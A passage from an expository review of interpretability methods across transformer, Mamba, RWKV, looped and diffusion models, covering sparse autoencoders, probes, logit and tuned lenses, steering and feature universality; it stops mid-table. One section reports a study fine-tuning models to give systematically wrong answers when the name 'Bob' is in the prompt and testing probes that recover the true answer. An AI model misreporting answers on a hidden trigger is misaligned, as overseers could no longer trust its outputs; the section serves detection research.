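A unit can score highly without being useful or advanced. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The program also measures visual similarity, so a unit that detects a broad category like "tools" could score badly even if it detects them perfectly.

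### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the answer is to look for directions instead of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the simplest version, which *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes, an encoder E turns the activations v into feature strengths f, and a decoder D turns these back into an approximation v̂:

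f = ReLU( E·(v − b) ), and v̂ = D·f + b,

where b is a learned offset. Training minimises

|v − v̂|² + λ·Σ f.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to use few of them at a time. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features. An SAE with three features could learn the directions for "dog", "car" and "lamp" in the two units that hold them. Given the activations (−0.50, 0.87), it would then assign "car" a strength of 1 and the others 0.

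The 2025 study trained SAEs on a CLIP vision transformer and gave each feature a monosemanticity score, which measures whether the feature responds to a single concept. A separate image model turns pictures into vectors, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of these vectors, with more weight on pairs whose pictures both activate the feature strongly. The best original coordinate scored 0.01 in every layer, while the best feature of an SAE of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. When people compared the top pictures for two features, they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

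The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Most of the original coordinates came from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis by design, so they are a weak baseline. The score also rescales each coordinate so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a coordinate is positive about as often as negative, an ordinary picture gets a weight near one half, so the score covers almost all pairs of pictures instead of only the most activating ones. MLP neurons would be a better baseline. In a small comparison using their own score, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a network's original layer and two kinds of SAE.

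An SAE also describes the network only approximately. With 20 active features per picture, the SAEs in the 2025 study reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, and with one feature only 31%. Allowing fewer active features made the remaining ones clearer but captured less of the variation. The features still affect behaviour. In the same study, strengthening a "pencil" feature in the image model of LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts pictures, turned a love poem the user had asked for into a text about pencils.

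### Which model measures the features?

The monosemanticity score depends heavily on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity between pictures was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A feature that fired on random pictures would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. In the paper's tests, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever network the SAE came from. If researchers use each network as its own encoder, they may mistake this offset for a difference in interpretability.

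Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder. For two pictures that activate the same feature, they compare the sets of all active SAE features, again by intersection over union. If one picture activates "wing", "beak" and "sky" and the other activates "wing", "beak" and "tree", the pictures share two of four features, so the score is 0.5. The differences between networks became much smaller with this score. But it relies on the SAE's own features, so it can't fully replace an outside check.

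Colin and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on the last layer of six vision transformers, but they used people to evaluate the features. Participants clicked where they thought a feature would fire in a new picture. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50. Other participants described the features in words, and the agreement score measures how similar their descriptions were.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Agreement |
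|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.52 |
| ViT-S/16 | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.44 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.46 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.43 |

Five of the six networks have nearly the same architecture and size, so most of these differences probably come from training. Networks whose features fired in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret. This property had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score, but across only six networks. The test may also favour class labels, because Colin and colleagues chose features that matter for classifying ImageNet pictures. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest clicking and agreement scores, so a feature can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it.

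All six networks are vision transformers. A fair comparison with CNNs would need the same SAE training and the same human test on both kinds of network. Researchers have already compared SAE features between transformer and Mamba language models.

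## Do probes and layer-by-layer readouts work equally well in every model?

Probes and layer-by-layer readouts both work on quite different architectures, but the best place to read activations varies from model to model, and a poor choice can make an interpretable model look uninterpretable. A probe tests whether a small classifier can find a chosen concept anywhere in a layer's activations. Unlike dissection, which looks for a concept that fits a given unit, a probe can therefore find concepts that have no unit of their own. Layer-by-layer readouts turn a language model's intermediate activations into words.

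### Linear probes on image models

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several CNNs to predict the image's class. Each probe computes softmax(W·h + b), where h is the layer's activations. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network. On ResNet-50, probe error fell from 94% at the earliest block they tested to 31% at the last. Later layers can't contain more information about the image than the pixels do, so the improvement means the network gradually rearranges the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

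Early CNN layers have too many activations for a practical probe, so Alain and Bengio averaged each ResNet channel over the whole grid. This leaves the probe with 256 numbers in an early layer and 2,048 in the last, which might put early layers at a disadvantage. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues kept several patches of the early grids separate to even this out, but the ResNet probes improved only slightly.

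Raghu and colleagues also trained probes on single positions. In the higher layers of ResNet-50, one position was enough to predict the class of the whole image fairly well, but in a ViT-B/32 with a class token, probes on single patches did poorly.

The class token, rather than attention, explains why probes on single patches do poorly in the ViT's higher layers. Raghu and colleagues trained another ViT that averages its final patch vectors instead of using a class token, with the same settings except for a lower initial learning rate. Single-patch probes did well in its higher layers, and one patch was about as informative as all of them together. The patch vectors were also less specific to their own part of the image. A class token lets each patch vector keep describing its own patch, whereas average pooling trains the network to put class information into every vector. Probing patches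 for the class is therefore harder in the class-token ViT than in the ResNet, but probing them for location is easier.

Probing the class token doesn't work at every depth. In the first half of ViT-B/16, the skip connections carry the token's vector forward with little change, and the layers alter it strongly only in the second half. An early probe on the class token may therefore fail even when the patch tokens already contain the information.

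Training data can matter as much as any of these factors. Probes on the middle layers of large ViTs were about 30 percentage points more accurate in models trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, than in those trained only on ImageNet.

### Control tasks

A probe has its own weights, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probe accuracy on a real task and a control task. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the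 accuracy on the control task.

These are the results for two layers of ELMo, an older recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The MLP probe is no better than the linear one at the real task but memorises far more. Selectivity also changes which layer looks better. Layer 1 gives higher accuracy, but perhaps only because word identity is easier to read from it. Comparisons between architectures have the same problem, since a model that preserves word identity well can produce accurate probes without representing grammar any better.

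A difference in selectivity between two models can come from the models as well as from the probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74% on random labels and 94% on real ones. It had the worst selectivity in the comparison, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Each random label depends on the word, and the model's activations contain the word, so the model can contribute to that success.

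Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The study scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes work about equally well on these two model families, which have very similar architectures.

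### Deriving the logit lens

The logit lens reads an intermediate layer without training a classifier. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream, so if h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, the model's scores for the next token are

scores = W · norm( h(ℓ) + the sum of all later updates ),

where W is the output matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens simply leaves out the later updates:

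lens(ℓ) = W · norm( h(ℓ) ).

This makes sense only if h(ℓ) is one of the terms in the final vector, which requires residual connections through the whole network. In a ResNet, the number of channels changes with depth, so the final classifier doesn't fit the earlier layers. Normalisation must also apply only to the copy of the stream that each layer reads. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, which changed everything already in it. Most recent transformers normalise each layer's input instead.

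The logit lens also relies on intermediate layers representing a prediction in the same coordinates as the last layer, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model has a two-word vocabulary and a stream with two coordinates, where the first coordinate is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". Halfway through, the stream is (2, 5) for one text and (1, 6) for another, and the later layers always add (0, −4). The final scores are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the model predicts "cat" for the first text and "dog" for the second. Applied at the halfway point, the logit lens gives "dog" for both, even though the stream already contains the information needed to tell the texts apart.

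Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, although all are transformers with much the same design. In one example on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was the word the model had just read.

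They also measured how far the lens systematically favours some words over others. Let p(v) be the average probability that the model gives to word v across many texts, and q(v) the average that the lens gives it. The bias is

Σ p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over the vocabulary.

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits, which means that the probabilities the lens gives to words the model tends to predict are on average about 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, the bias between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, was only 0.0068 bits.

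### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repaired the lens by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned(ℓ) = W · norm( A·h(ℓ) + b ).

The vector b stands in for what the later layers add on average, such as the (0, −4) in the example. The matrix A translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training makes the result match the model's final prediction rather than the correct next word, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't represent.

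The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo and predicted text better on every model family that Belrose and colleagues tried. The tuned lens also seems to rely on much the same information as the model. Removing the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens usually had a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

Each model needs its own tuned lens, but a lens can still work after the model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, the lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

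### Tied embeddings in Mamba

Both lenses require a residual stream and normalisation, which Mamba has, and neither depends on attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4, another language model that carries a fixed-size state forward. They compared these models with Pythia transformers trained on the same text collection, the Pile. On all three architectures, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth.

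In Mamba's early layers, however, the logit lens was far worse than on RWKV-v4, and both lenses mostly returned the most recent input word.

The likely reason is that Mamba uses one matrix both to look up the vector of each input token and to score the possible outputs. Let e(i) be the vector of token i. Before the first layer, the residual stream contains only e(i), and the lens scores every token j by the dot product e(i)·e(j). If the vectors have similar lengths, token i itself gets the highest score. The Pythia and RWKV-v4 models use separate matrices, so the lens has no such built-in tendency to return the input token.

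The tuned lens also predicted worse on Mamba than on Pythia or RWKV-v4 at the same relative depth, and Paulo and colleagues suspect the same cause. If they are right, state-space layers aren't responsible for the difference, because developers can choose shared or separate matrices for any language model. BLOOM and OPT-125M also share their matrices, which is consistent with the echo that Belrose and colleagues saw. But GPT-2 shares its matrices too, and the logit lens works fairly well on it, so sharing doesn't always make the readout worse. Training a Mamba with separate matrices would show how much of the gap is due to sharing.

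### Steering Mamba and RWKV

Steering vectors use activations to change a model's behaviour instead of reading it. Researchers collect activations from examples that show some behaviour and from examples that don't, and take the difference between the two averages:

v(ℓ) = mean of h(ℓ) with the behaviour − mean of h(ℓ) without it.

They then add a multiple of v(ℓ) to the residual stream while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, made-up facts and a wish to survive. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text, after fine-tuning both on the same conversations. They also compared RWKV-v5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat.

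Steering had moderate effects on both smaller models, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.20 on BTLM. For some behaviours, it had almost no effect on either. Among the larger models, steering affected RWKV less than Llama for some behaviours, but its effects on RWKV were more regular. Llama sometimes responded erratically when the researchers increased the steering multiple.

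These differences are hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the same factors in every model but didn't adjust for their length, so one model may have received a stronger push than another. They also reported the layer with the largest effect, which tends to favour models with noisier responses. The comparison with Llama is even weaker because Llama's pretraining and chat training differed from RWKV's.

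Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues computed a second vector from this state and added it to the state once, just before the answer. RWKV then told a story in French about a dog. Using both vectors usually had slightly more effect than using one, but less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

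### Probes for answers that a model misreports

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether probes can recover a correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 question-answering tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, counting only cases where the two names call for different answers. An AUROC of 1 means the probe always favours the truth, and 0 means it always favours Bob's answer.

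An anomaly detector combined the same probes' outputs from all layers. It was meant to distinguish hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice.

| Type of probe | Mamba, correct answer | BTLM, correct answer | Mamba, anomaly | BTLM, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
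| CCS, which uses no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

(For regression on pairs, the summary table by Paulo and colleagues prints 0.52 for BTLM, but their scores for the 11 tasks average 0.71.)

The probes found the correct answer slightly better on Mamba, and the anomaly detector worked slightly better on BTLM, but neither difference is convincing. Nearly half of Mamba's advantage with logistic regression comes from multiplication, where the probe scored 0.83 on Mamba and 0.48 on BTLM. With difference in means, most of the advantage comes from science questions. The probes also failed in similar places on both models. They were close to chance on modular arithmetic, but the models themselves were poor at that task with Alice in the prompt, so there may have been little knowledge to find. CCS dropped to 0.54 on both models when it was trained on prompts with both names.

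This is the most closely matched comparison of probes across the two architectures, and it suggests that probes work about equally well on a residual stream whether attention or a state-space layer writes to it. But it covers one model of each kind, and none of the probes read Mamba's recurrent state. A fixed error triggered by a name is also a much simpler target than deception that a model works out for itself.

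### Readable layers and steerable layers

Steering can fail at a layer where a probe works well. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on five groups of questions with one-word answers, such as capitals and simple sums. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

The plain logit lens was a better guide. Billa measured how often its top word was the correct answer at each layer, and steering usually worked at the layers where this score was higher. In each of five models, a concept pair's best lens score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, across 24 pairs such as "Europe" and "Asia". Some of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that the lens never detects also don't respond to steering. Without most of those concepts,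 the correlation was still 0.84 or higher on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B but only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

Billa explains that adding a vector d to the stream changes the scores by roughly W·d, ignoring normalisation, so steering towards "Paris" works if W·d favours "Paris". A trained probe, however, can separate two groups of examples along any direction, including ones with little influence on the output.

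The best layer to steer depends on what researchers want to change. Paulo and colleagues found that the middle layers worked best for general behaviours. In Billa's tests of one-word answers on Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer did almost nothing, and the useful layers were near the end.

Billa also compared the two lenses and found a difference between model families. At the last layer of a small Qwen model, accuracy on geography questions fell to 0.002 with the logit lens, but the tuned lens restored it to 0.576. On Gemma-2-2B, the tuned lens raised accuracy in the middle layers but didn't remove the drop at the last layer. Billa concludes that Gemma's last layer may represent information differently.

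The logit lens should reproduce the model's output exactly after the last layer, whatever the representation looks like, because there are no later updates to leave out. A drop in the lens's performance at that point suggests that the activations came from before the last layer or that the final normalisation was applied twice. The second mistake is easy to make because a widely used software library returns the last activations already normalised. Checking whether the lens matches the model's output after the last layer would show whether there was a mistake of this kind.

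The tuned lens was the better readout, but the logit lens was better at identifying which layer to steer. On Gemma, the logit lens picked the best layer or one nearly as good for four of the five groups of questions, while the tuned lens did so for only one. Billa also ran the logit lens on Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B. As in the transformers, correct answers were absent from most of the early layers and appeared late, and the best lens score was usually close to the model's own accuracy. Billa didn't test steering on these two models.

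### The Jacobian lens

A newer readout replaces the trained correction with one computed from the model itself. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in 2026 as the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it averages how a small change in the residual stream would change the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ), and lens(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ)·h(ℓ) ) ).

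The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, so it can include a concept that the model is using but hasn't yet expressed in its output. The readouts were noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

The lens also provides a steering vector for every word in the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested such vectors on 19 language models from five families by adding them 53% of the way through each model. In 18 of the models, this made the chosen word the top prediction for 92% to 100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, it worked for only 52% of the words at that depth, but for 98.7% when the vectors were added 73% of the way through. Comparing the models only at the 53% depth would have made Qwen3-8B look much harder to steer than it is.

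### Looped models and latent reasoning

Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token, which lets them compute for longer without writing out intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two of them, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, with an ordinary language model, Qwen3.6-27B. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in this study, and two closing layers called the coda.

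The table shows how often the top word of the plain logit lens was the token that the model went on to produce:

| Model | During the computation | At the end of a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | At most 9% in layers 8 to 40 | Has no loops |
| Ouro-2.6B | 1–7% in the middle of a loop | 64–71% at the end of a loop |
| Huginn-0125 | 15–25% throughout the loops | 63% after the coda |

Training explains much of this pattern. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so the output matrix works there and almost nowhere else. Huginn was not trained this way, but its number of loops varied at random during training. Wang and Reid suggest that its output layers therefore had to work with activations from many depths, which would make all of those activations weakly readable.

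According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), Ouro can apply its output matrix directly at the end of a loop, while Huginn's activations have to pass through the coda first. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Huginn's coda to build a "coda lens" and compared it with the logit lens on 100 arithmetic questions. The two lenses gave very different results. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens often produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output feeds both the coda and the next loop.

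Wang and Reid didn't see such jumps in the logit lens. They used general chat prompts and counted how often the logit lens matched the next token, whereas Lu and colleagues used arithmetic prompts and averaged the rank of the predicted token. Running both measures on the same prompts would show whether the measure or the task accounts for the difference.

Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden reasoning steps. If Huginn solved 2·3 + 1 in stages, 6 should become prominent before 7. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result usually ranked higher from the start. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though they note that their tools could have missed it.

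The Jacobian lens gave a clearer result on Ouro. Wang and Reid used the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". A lens aimed at the model's final output showed only punctuation during the first three loops. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, appeared from the second loop on. On Huginn, a lens could read only about two loops ahead. Using a separate lens for each stretch of loops, Wang and Reid could read the answer to an easier question from the second or third loop to the last. But when Huginn answered a version of the boot question wrongly, "Italy" hardly appeared, which fits the doubts of Lu and colleagues about intermediate steps.

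Steering also has to follow the model's loops. Ouro rebuilds its intermediate concepts in every loop, so a change has to continue through all the remaining loops to last. On Huginn, changes work only in about the last two loops before the point they target, because the model feeds the original input back in on every loop. Someone who steered either model in one early layer, as is common with ordinary transformers, might wrongly conclude that it doesn't respond to steering.

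### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and revise many positions over a series of steps, rather than writing from left to right, so a readout has to specify both a layer and a step. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the logit lens to four such models and recorded how often the intermediate prediction matched the final text. Predictions formed gradually across layers and steps in the two small models, MDLM and SEDD, but appeared abruptly at certain layers in the larger DREAM-7B and LLaDA-8B. The reason for this difference is unclear because the models differ in design and training as well as size.

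The lens also needs changes for these models. MDLM and SEDD adjust their final normalisation to the amount of noise left in the text, so the study also tested a version of the lens that includes this adjustment. DREAM's predictions are offset by one position, as in a model that writes from left to right, so a lens that ignored the offset would compare each prediction with the wrong token.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of models that process protein sequences, trained its tuned lenses for masked and diffusion models only on the masked positions. At the other positions, the model's input already contains the token, so a lens could score well by copying it, much as the early layers of Mamba return the most recent input word.

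## Do features and circuits found in one language model appear in others?

Researchers train a new probe or tuned lens for each model, so these methods can work on two models that compute things quite differently. The universality hypothesis is the stronger claim that language models learn many of the same features and circuits. If it is true, someone who has worked out a circuit in one model only has to find it in the next. The best comparison of a transformer with Mamba supports the hypothesis fairly well, but the evidence for claims about different kinds of attention is weaker.

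### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The two models share a training dataset, the Pile, and a tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after every layer of each model. An SAE rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. Each of the trained SAEs had 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream.

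The two models don't share a coordinate system, so it makes no sense to compare the directions of their features. Wang and colleagues compared when the features fire. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and looked for the Mamba feature that best followed each Pythia feature:

ρ(i) = the highest correlation between p(i) and m(j), over all Mamba features j,

where p(i) and m(j) are the lists of the two features' activations on the million tokens. A value of 1 means that the features rise and fall together throughout the text.

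The average was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95. Some of the shortfall from 1 has nothing to do with architecture, since training is partly random. To measure this part, Wang and colleagues made two more comparisons:

| Pythia's features compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| A Pythia trained with another random seed | 0.76 |
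| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall appears even between two models with the same architecture. Comparing Pythia with Mamba instead of a second Pythia lowers the average correlation by only 0.02, and makes almost no difference for more than 60% of the features. The true drop may be slightly larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search had twice as many candidates and a better chance of finding a good match. Repeating the experiment with RWKV gave slightly lower correlations than with Mamba.

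Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba. When Wang and colleagues compared single neurons instead of SAE features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

Simple features matched much better than complex ones, which the average doesn't show. Features with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Features for broader themes usually had a best correlation between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below about 0.2 seldom had a clear meaning. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so the difference isn't specific to Mamba. Two features can also respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation. The evidence for universality is therefore strongest for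 the simplest features, which are probably the least interesting.

### How far two SAEs agree on one model

Even two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter matching rule and found less agreement. They trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and paired the features one to one. They counted a pair as shared only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions.

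By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 features on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, while two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries generally overlapped less. SAEs that keep only the K strongest features also overlapped less than the older kind with a sparsity penalty, which Wang and colleagues used. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

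Two SAEs can share few features and still capture the same information. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional part of the activations with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the two SAEs share no features by the 0.7 rule.

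*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, across several models, layers and types of sparse autoencoder (SAE), the features that change from seed to seed lie mostly in low-dimensional subspaces that are reproducible. These features also matter little individually, because the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Counting every feature equally therefore understates how similar two SAEs are.

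### Near-complete overlap or almost none

Two newer comparisons of Mamba with a transformer reached opposite conclusions. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta et al., 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and GPT-2 Small.

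| Study | Features per SAE | What counts as a match | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 24,576 in both models | Highest correlation, with no cut-off | New SAEs, new Pythia | Average of 0.74 |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | 12,288 for Mamba, 32,768 for Pythia | Overlap above 0.35 | None | 99.98% |
| Mohan and colleagues | 230 | Unspecified | None | 5% |

Nagaraj and colleagues recorded only whether a feature was on or off at each token. Their overlap score is intersection over union, as in Network Dissection, but counted over tokens instead of pixels. All but three of Mamba's 12,288 features scored above 0.35, and none scored above 0.41. If two features score 0.41 and fire equally often, they fire together on only about 58% of the tokens where each is active. That is a modest overlap for the study's best match, given how many near-perfect matches Wang and colleagues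 found.

Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.35 after looking at the scores, so it doesn't tell us how unrelated features would do. If two independent features each fire on a share q of all tokens, their expected overlap is

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q).

Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens would have an overlap score of about 0.005 by chance, so a score of 0.35 would be strong evidence of a relationship. If each fired on 52% of tokens, they would score about 0.35 by chance, and the same score would be no evidence at all. A Pythia feature that was almost always on would score even higher by chance, because its overlap with any Mamba feature would be about the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fires. A few such features could give every Mamba feature a fairly high match, which might explain why all the scores fall between 0.23 and 0.41. Nagaraj and colleagues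 suggest scoring random pairs as a next step, and knowing the firing rates would be just as useful.

The 5% figure has different problems. Mohan and colleagues report it in one sentence of an appendix and don't define "transferable". Their SAE compresses 768 activations into 230 features because they wanted a compact summary rather than a list of single concepts. Most SAEs have many more features than inputs. With so few features, each one has to combine several concepts, and two models with the same concepts could combine them differently. GPT-2 Small and Mamba also learned from different text. The same appendix reports that 78% of features persist across Mamba models of different sizes, but this can be compared with the 5% only if both figures use the same criterion.

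Whether two features count as a match can depend on the matching rule alone. If two features each fire on 100 tokens out of a million and have 60 of those tokens in common, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, which is higher than for any pair in the study by Nagaraj and colleagues. Their correlation is about 0.60, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject them. The baseline matters just as much. Two SAEs on one model share only 42% of their features, so finding under a strict rule that 40% match across architectures would be little evidence that the architectures differ.

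The comparison by Wang and colleagues is the most informative of the three because it has baselines, equal dictionaries and shared training data. Still, it covers only small models, and a correlation shows only that two features fire on the same text. Ablating matched features in both models and comparing how the predictions change would directly test whether the models use them for the same purpose.

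### The induction circuit

Circuit analysis provides some causal evidence of this kind. The standard example is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Anna Berg" and reaches "Anna" again, the model predicts "Berg".

When "Anna Berg" appears in a text and "Anna" later appears again, a transformer predicts "Berg" mainly through two attention heads. A previous-token head copies information about the first "Anna" to the position of "Berg". At the second "Anna", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Berg" and copies it to the output.

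Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit with path patching. This method replaces one activation with the value it has when the model reads an altered text, such as one with another surname, and lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes. Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second "Anna" lowered the score (logit) of the correct token by 8 to 10. The same change in layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2, and in most other layers it had little effect.

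They then traced how the name gets into this state. Before Mamba updates its state, a short convolution mixes each token with the three tokens before it. In "Anna Berg went home", the convolution combines "Anna" and "Berg" at the position of "went", and the pair enters the state there. Replacing the state's input at "went" lowered the correct token's score by 9 to 17, while replacing it at "Berg" barely changed the score.

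Wang and colleagues call this one-token delay the off-by-one motif. It also appeared in indirect object identification, a task where the model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers don't know why Mamba delays the information, since nothing in the design prevents it from writing the name into the state immediately.

The circuits in Mamba and the transformer thus both join each token to the one before it and look up the pair later, but they do this in different locations. Someone who used the transformer circuit as a guide and patched Mamba's state input at "Berg" would find nothing there, and might wrongly conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit.

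### Same task, different mechanism

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) nearly reached that conclusion in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* before they looked inside Mamba's layers. They trained small models of seven designs to look up a value in a list. For example, given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer "3".

Arora and colleagues damaged the right key in the list, the first "C", and then restored the original activations between the first two layers at one position at a time. If restoring them at "3" brings back the answer, the first layer has joined the key to its value, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring them at the final "C" works, the first layer has already completed the whole lookup. This table shows the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models:

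| Design | Original list | Damaged key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
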